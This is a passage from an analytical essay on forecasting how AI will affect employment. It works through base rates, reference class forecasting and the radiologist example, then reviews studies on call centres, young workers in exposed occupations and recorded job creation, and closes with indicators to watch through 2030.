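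Demand may matter more than any of these. A Vancouver hospital that replaced film with digital images found that its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Nobody lost a job, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have since added to the work. Bessen makes the same argument about cloth, and it has the same limit here, because growth in scanning could slow while the software keeps improving.

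Hinton's advice and his prediction should therefore be judged separately. His advice to stop training radiologists was bad, and anyone who followed it missed a well-paid career. His prediction about the technology is harder to judge. He said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that radiologists would work alongside AI. Software outperformed some groups of radiologists on narrow tests as early as 2017, but it had not replaced them in ordinary hospital practice by the end of his ten-year window.

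It is too early to tell whether AI will displace radiologists. The number of elevator operators was still rising a quarter of a century after the invention that eventually eliminated their jobs. In a 2024 survey, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and most of the products Mousa describes look for a single condition in a single type of image. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that some systems now produce preliminary interpretations, whereas earlier inventions mostly gave radiologists more to look at. Displacement would start when software signed reports without a doctor, which hospitals have hardly begun to allow.

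Long-term projections do not settle whether AI will reduce the need for radiologists. The American College of Radiology's *Crossing the Finish Line* projects 20.9% more radiologists by 2055 if they keep leaving the profession at recent rates and the number of training posts stays the same. It projects that demand for scans will grow by 17% to 25%, depending on the type, so the shortage would stay about the same. The projection is useful for deciding how many doctors to train next year, but it is less reliable over thirty years because it assumes that a scan will keep needing as much of a doctor's attention as it does now.

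Some people extend the example to occupations Hinton never mentioned. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) opens with his forecast and then describes a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, so a shortage of them is not evidence about software that reads the images. The article also suggests that AI may be shutting beginners out by taking over the routine work they used to learn on, but gives no figures.

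The radiologist example has a selection problem as well. Handel's list of supposedly threatened jobs also included telemarketers, but people retell the radiology forecast because a famous scientist made it confidently and it failed.

| Example | Direction of bias | What it can still support |
|---|---|---|
| Factory weavers | Too optimistic: omits the hand weavers and stops before textile jobs declined | Cheaper products can increase an occupation's employment for decades |
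| Hand-loom weavers | Too pessimistic if the power loom gets all the blame, or if they stand for all workers | Workers can keep their occupation and lose most of their pay |
| 60% in new job titles | Too optimistic: counts titles people hold now and omits lost work | Over a lifetime, new specialities can employ a large share of workers |
| Horses | Too pessimistic: one case, chosen for its extreme ending | Nothing guarantees that the market value of labour will cover the cost of living |
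| Radiologists | Too optimistic if treated as finished | Good test results do not quickly remove jobs when demand is growing and the law requires a human |

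## Turning the sample into a forecast about AI

A fair sample of past cases can give a forecaster a base rate, which a handful of famous examples cannot. The usual method for applying a base rate is reference class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s because planners tend to focus on a project's details and ignore how similar projects turned out. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later used it to forecast cost overruns on railways and roads.

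The forecaster chooses the reference class, calculates how often the outcome occurred in it, widens the range to allow for a small or dependent sample, and then adjusts for known differences between the past cases and the new one. The adjustment comes last because a forecaster who starts with the differences will probably find enough of them to support what they already believed.

### From a base rate to a range

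For AI, a sensible reference class would be every case in the sample where a technology closely matched an occupation's main tasks, whatever happened to the occupation afterward. A narrower class, such as office occupations after 1950, would resemble AI's case more closely but contain fewer examples. The forecaster should choose a class before calculating its rate, and publish the rates for any other classes they considered.

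Suppose, in an invented example, that the class contains 20 cases and that 6 of the occupations suffered a severe decline, losing at least half of their jobs within twenty years. The raw share is 30%, but with only 20 cases luck matters a good deal. A simple way to allow for it is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before looking at the cases. The estimate becomes

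(6 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 32%,

and the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 15% and 52%.

That range is too narrow if the cases are not independent. Office computers took work from typists, file clerks and typesetters in the same decades, so three severe declines among them amount to less than three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the 20 cases come from 4 waves of technology, with 5 occupations in each, and the outcomes within a wave have a correlation of 0.5. (At 0 they would be unrelated, and at 1 the five occupations would always share the same fate.) The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would be equally informative, is

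20 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 6.7.

The forecaster then repeats the calculation as if 2 out of 6.7 cases had ended in severe decline.

| Assumption | Effective cases | Severe declines | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cases are independent | 20 | 6 | 32% | 15–52% |
| Four waves, correlation of 0.5 | 6.7 | 2 | 35% | 9–67% |

The range widens from 37 percentage points to 58. Adding more occupations from the same waves hardly narrows it. With 50 occupations per wave, the sample would contain 200 cases, but its effective size would still be under 8.

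AI is also a single wave, so the fates of the occupations it affects are probably linked too. A beta distribution is a standard model for rates that differ between groups. With the same 30% average and 0.5 correlation, it implies that fewer than a tenth of occupations decline severely in about 43% of waves, and more than half do in about 27%. A forecast that about a third of exposed occupations will collapse could therefore be right on average and still describe any one wave poorly.

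The last step is to adjust for how AI differs from earlier waves, which is easiest to do with odds. A 32% chance is odds of 7 to 15, or 0.47. A forecaster who thinks AI's breadth doubles the odds of a severe decline would move to 48%, and one who thinks slow adoption halves them would move to 19%. Both figures are well inside the range of 9% to 67%, so the shortage of independent waves adds at least as much uncertainty as a moderate disagreement about AI.

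### Whether the past cases apply

Optimists often point to repeated false alarms. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes how Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", and in 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could. The article presents these alongside a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

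The list is a sample selected on the outcome, since its entries are famous for being wrong. Someone who warned in 1770 that machines would end hand spinning would have been right. Simon's prediction also concerned what machines would be able to do, so its failure is little evidence of what happens to employment once they can do it. The list is a good reason to distrust confident dates but a weak reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

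Slow adoption is a better argument, though the evidence depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang report in a November 2026 paper that 45% of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs by mid-2026. They count from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, and conclude that AI has spread about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the personal computer, which took sixteen years to reach a similar share. But few workers ever used GPT-2. Generative AI took under four years to reach that share after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas computers took twelve years after the launch of the IBM PC.

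AI use is still limited. Workers spent 4.1–6.3% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and 24% of American businesses with employees were using AI in October 2026. A forecaster can accept that AI has spread unusually quickly and still expect most of its effects on employment to come later.

The other side argues mainly from AI's breadth, its reach into cognitive work, and its ability to do newly created work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that large language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of 19%. The automatic telephone switch affected one occupation, but not the office and restaurant jobs that young women took instead. If one technology affects both an occupation and the jobs its workers would likely move to, those workers have fewer alternatives.

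In their patent study, Liu and colleagues found that office technology was associated with job losses in cognitive work after 1960. The common argument that earlier machines replaced physical effort and complemented thinking, while AI replaces thinking, is therefore too simple. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) makes this argument in *AI and the Economy*, a general essay without new data. AI differs from earlier technology in how much cognitive work it can do, and the difference may be very large. By 2025, AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks.

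The best reason to depart from a historical base rate is that AI may also take over the new tasks it creates. Reinstatement happens when people are better or cheaper than machines at the tasks that a technology creates. Smith reports that many people in the technology industry expect AI to take over these tasks until none are left for people. He replies that software engineers now decide what code to request, check it and fit it into products, and that their share of American employment has been rising.

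His example is good evidence that AI has created work so far. But an AI system could also learn to check and integrate code, so the forecast depends on how long people keep each new task. The historical sample can't be used to estimate this, because its machines could not move on to the work they had created, just as an automatic switchboard could not become a typist.

The direction of the change may also surprise both sides. In his comment on the patent study, Kerr wrote that people in the mid-2000s might have foreseen smartphones handling payments and navigation, but few would have guessed that ride-hailing would be their largest effect on work. He had expected far more from a website for hiring office workers anywhere in the world.

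### One history of whole economies

Even knowing exactly how often occupations severely decline would not give the chance of economy-wide job loss. Many occupations can collapse while total employment grows, as happened in twentieth-century America. Total employment can also fall without any occupation declining severely, if every occupation shrinks a little.

There is no useful sample of whole economies either. Suppose a forecaster counts steam, electricity and computers as three waves, and accepts that none caused lasting mass unemployment across a whole country. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance that the next wave will do so is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. With a prior equivalent to having already seen one such case in 20 waves, the estimate is about 4%. Both estimates use the same three waves, so the difference comes from the starting assumption.

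Counting each country separately would not help much, because the same machines reached many countries at about the same time and trade spread the effects. Lancashire's mills, for example, took work from spinners in India. Forecasts of economy-wide unemployment therefore have to rest on an argument about mechanisms, and anyone who attaches a percentage to such a forecast should say that the figure is a judgement.

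### A projection from past patents

Liu and colleagues used their historical estimates to project what AI will do to the demand for different occupations over the next decade. Their projection assumes that:

- AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year of preparation to learn, half of the work in tasks that take one to five years, and none in tasks that take longer;
- the cost of AI will fall by 14% a year, as the cost of computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015, which makes it 78% cheaper after ten years;
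- businesses will replace workers with AI as readily as they replaced them with past technologies, once the cost falls.

The results reverse the historical pattern, which favoured better-educated, better-paid and more female occupations. The table gives the projected differences in annual growth in percentage points. One version of the projection uses the rule above to decide which tasks AI can do, and the other uses published ratings of which tasks large language models can speed up.

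| Comparison | Main version | Published ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated occupations, compared with the least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| Managers, compared with middle-skill manual workers | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales staff and professionals, compared with middle-skill manual workers | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerks and technicians, compared with middle-skill manual workers | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Occupations with the highest share of women, compared with the lowest | −0.53 | −0.56 |

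Over ten years these differences add up to about 3% to 11%, which is modest compared with the declines in typist or teller jobs. The figures are also relative, so clerical jobs could grow if manual jobs grew faster.

Liu and colleagues tried leaving out the new products that AI might make possible, and letting productivity gains in one industry spill over into others. Neither change made much difference. Changing the list of tasks that AI can do nearly doubled some of the effects, so the results depend more on that list than on the two economic assumptions. All the versions also assume the same fall in cost and the same willingness to replace workers, so their agreement doesn't test those assumptions.

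The assumption about experience already looks cautious, given how well AI has performed against professionals. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the model also leaves out new tasks and any AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. At the discussion of the paper, the economist Michèle Tertilt doubted the result for women, since nursing, teaching and childcare seem hard to automate. Dimitris Papanikolaou, a co-author, replied that the result came from the concentration of women in clerical work. Kerr thought that if AI developed together with robotics, "all bets are off" about which occupations would be most threatened.

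### Why losses appear before new work

Esposito and Zhang, who work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI systems, argue that official figures record job losses sooner than job creation. An established business can use AI to answer its customers' support requests with fewer staff almost at once. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, find buyers and get any necessary approvals before hiring anyone. Until then, the entrepreneur may work alone and not appear on any payroll.

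They look for this sequence in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million on balance. Part of this difference is automatic, since a firm in its first year has no earlier jobs to lose. Their comparison between industries is more informative. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation patents had about 5 points less employment at older firms than they otherwise would have had, and this estimate is fairly precise. By 1998, the same industries had about 6 points more employment at newer firms, but the standard error is 7, so the recovery may not have happened.

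Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which AI becomes 50% more efficient and makes new projects easier to start. If the gain arrives suddenly, paid hours fall by 4.6% and recover in about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to the real pace, hours fall by at most 0.23% and recover in just under seven years. Whether hours end up higher depends on how people respond to being richer. If their preference for leisure is stronger, hours are still about half a percent lower after fifteen years, though they consume more.

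Late recording makes the slower path look worse. If new work takes one to three years on average to enter the statistics, the same dip appears as a fall of 0.6–1.0%, and recovery appears to take 8 to 12 years. A forecaster who saw only the recorded figures would overestimate displacement for most of that time.

The model assumes that AI improves once and then stops, which rules out AI continuing to take over the new work. It is also hard to refute. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the recovery might not show up in official figures until some time between 2030 and 2034, and until then someone could attribute almost any run of moderate job losses to a delay in recording.

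Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries and found that, by early 2026, those more exposed to language models had neither clearly larger job losses at existing workplaces nor more jobs at new ones. Their model predicts this result, but so does the assumption that AI has had no effect on payrolls. Because the result is equally likely under both explanations, it should not change a forecast.

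They propose measuring the balance directly with a net reinstatement ratio:

paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours displaced from established work.

A ratio above one means that new work uses more paid hours than automation removed. Nobody has calculated it for AI. A rough historical analogue is the work in new job titles between 1990 and 2018 divided by the jobs lost in shrinking occupations. This ratio is 2.92 if only outright losses count, and 1.09 if occupations that grew more slowly than total employment also count as losing jobs. Both figures are subject to the problems of the job title data.

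Some signs of new activity have appeared outside payrolls. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find that generative AI raised firm formation by 10–20% in the industries where it helps most. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, more than the 0.89 million jobs private employers added. Most of those businesses are part-time, and some of their owners may be people who could not find a job.

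### What the null results leave open

Most studies that compare occupations with more and less exposure to generative AI have found no clear difference in employment. AI may have had little effect, or the data may be too imprecise to detect a larger one. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how large an effect the results would still allow.

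Meng and Chen start from workers' reports that generative AI saves them 1.4–2.2% of their working hours. In the most extreme case, employers would turn all of that saved time into fewer jobs, which Meng and Chen express as about 0.36 units of lost employment for each unit of time spent using AI. They then used the government's household survey to re-estimate a well-known comparison by the Budget Lab, a Yale research centre. The largest loss compatible with the data was 0.39, slightly above the extreme case. In a second comparison, the largest compatible loss was 0.45, against an extreme case of 0.35.

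Neither comparison can therefore rule out that every hour saved became an hour of lost employment, which would be very roughly 2 to 3.5 million jobs in a workforce of about 160 million. The same figures are compatible with no loss at all. Workers may misjudge how much time they save, and Meng and Chen made several of their technical choices after seeing the results, which is a problem because 0.39 and 0.36 are so close.

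The calculation also limits how bad AI's effect on jobs can have been up to mid-2026, because people were not yet using AI enough to save many hours. It is much less informative about a future in which they use it for a quarter of the working day. Meng and Chen recommend measuring AI hours in the same occupations whose employment researchers are tracking, since better employment data alone would not show whether the exposed occupations use AI more.

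### Call centres

Call centres are an obvious place to look for early losses because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009. Those were the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

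A worldwide count avoids treating a call centre's move from Ohio to Manila as a loss. Revelio Labs also compares call centres with other office work. In middle-income countries, employment in the two moved together until ChatGPT appeared, after which call centre employment stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The company does not prove that chatbots were responsible, and its data, which come largely from online profiles, may cover call centre workers poorly.

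Few of the workers who leave do better. Of those who move, 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

A writer who wanted a more hopeful example could choose the Philippines. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that employment in the country's outsourcing industry, about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still growing. That industry includes computing and other business services as well as call centres, so both accounts may be correct. The worldwide figure is the better basis for a forecast because nobody picked it for its result.

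The worldwide decline is about 2% a year. If it continued at that pace, call centres would lose about a fifth of their jobs in a decade, less than the quarter or more per decade that the fastest-shrinking American occupations lost in Handel's data.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

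The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it for help. By the same measure, the gap has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the paper reported gaps of 13% and 16%, but those figures were adjusted for conditions at each firm, so comparing them with 19% would exaggerate the growth.

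Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Meng and Chen add that young workers in the same kinds of occupation also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

The main sample also has a survivorship problem because it includes only firms that were in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It leaves out both firms that closed and the new firms where Esposito and Zhang expect new work to appear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they allowed firms to enter and leave the sample, but ADP's customers may not represent new businesses well.

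French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from that elsewhere.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in unemployment. The rate among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

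These findings are compatible. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer but takes a hospital job instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Much the same happened to young women after dial telephones arrived. Unemployment figures would also not show a small fall in pay, like the one some of those women experienced.

For workers of all ages taken together, the effect is small so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June 2026, employment had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in their whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap is roughly half a percentage point a year, close to what Liu and colleagues projected for several of their groups, although the two studies' groups are not the same.

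### What should change a forecast, and when

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one view of the future than another. If a forecaster gives an occupation a 32% chance of severe decline, then sees an event they consider three times as likely if that decline is coming as if it is not, the odds triple and the forecast rises to about 59%. Writing down the events, dates and ratios in advance helps, since almost anything can look like confirmation afterwards.

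Some of the necessary figures already appear regularly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) is part of a monthly series that tracks employment by age and AI exposure. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different thresholds and dates from those below.

| What to watch | Check by | Expect more displacement if | Expect less if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs | End of 2027 | The gap spreads to workers over 25, or dismissals rise | It closes, or disappears among equally educated workers |
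| Unemployment and pay of recent graduates | Summer 2028 | Either worsens compared with older graduates | Both hold up while exposed jobs keep shrinking |
| Worldwide call centre employment | December 2028 | It is more than 13% below its 2023 peak | It has stabilised or recovered |
| Hours spent using AI | When they reach 15% of working time | Employment in exposed occupations falls as use rises | No gap appears despite much greater use |
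| Firms founded since late 2022 | End of 2029 | They sell a great deal but hire few people | They hire on the scale of earlier new firms |
| American unemployment | Mid-2030 | It is 10% or more without an ordinary recession | It is near its usual level |

The 13% threshold for call centres is the loss over five years if jobs decline by a quarter per decade. The 15% of working time matters because AI would then save about 5% of all hours, if it still saves about a third of the time people spend using it. Job losses on that scale would be much easier to detect than today's 2%. The date for unemployment matches Amodei's warning, first given in May 2025.

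A forecaster should also be willing to revise the forecast before all of these dates arrive. If dismissals of experienced workers in exposed occupations began to rise in several countries during 2027, that would be much stronger evidence than another year of slow hiring, because slow hiring has many causes and the history of telephone operators suggests that people entering the workforce can often adapt. If AI use tripled and the gap between occupations did not widen, a forecaster who had adjusted the forecast for AI's breadth should reverse much of that adjustment.
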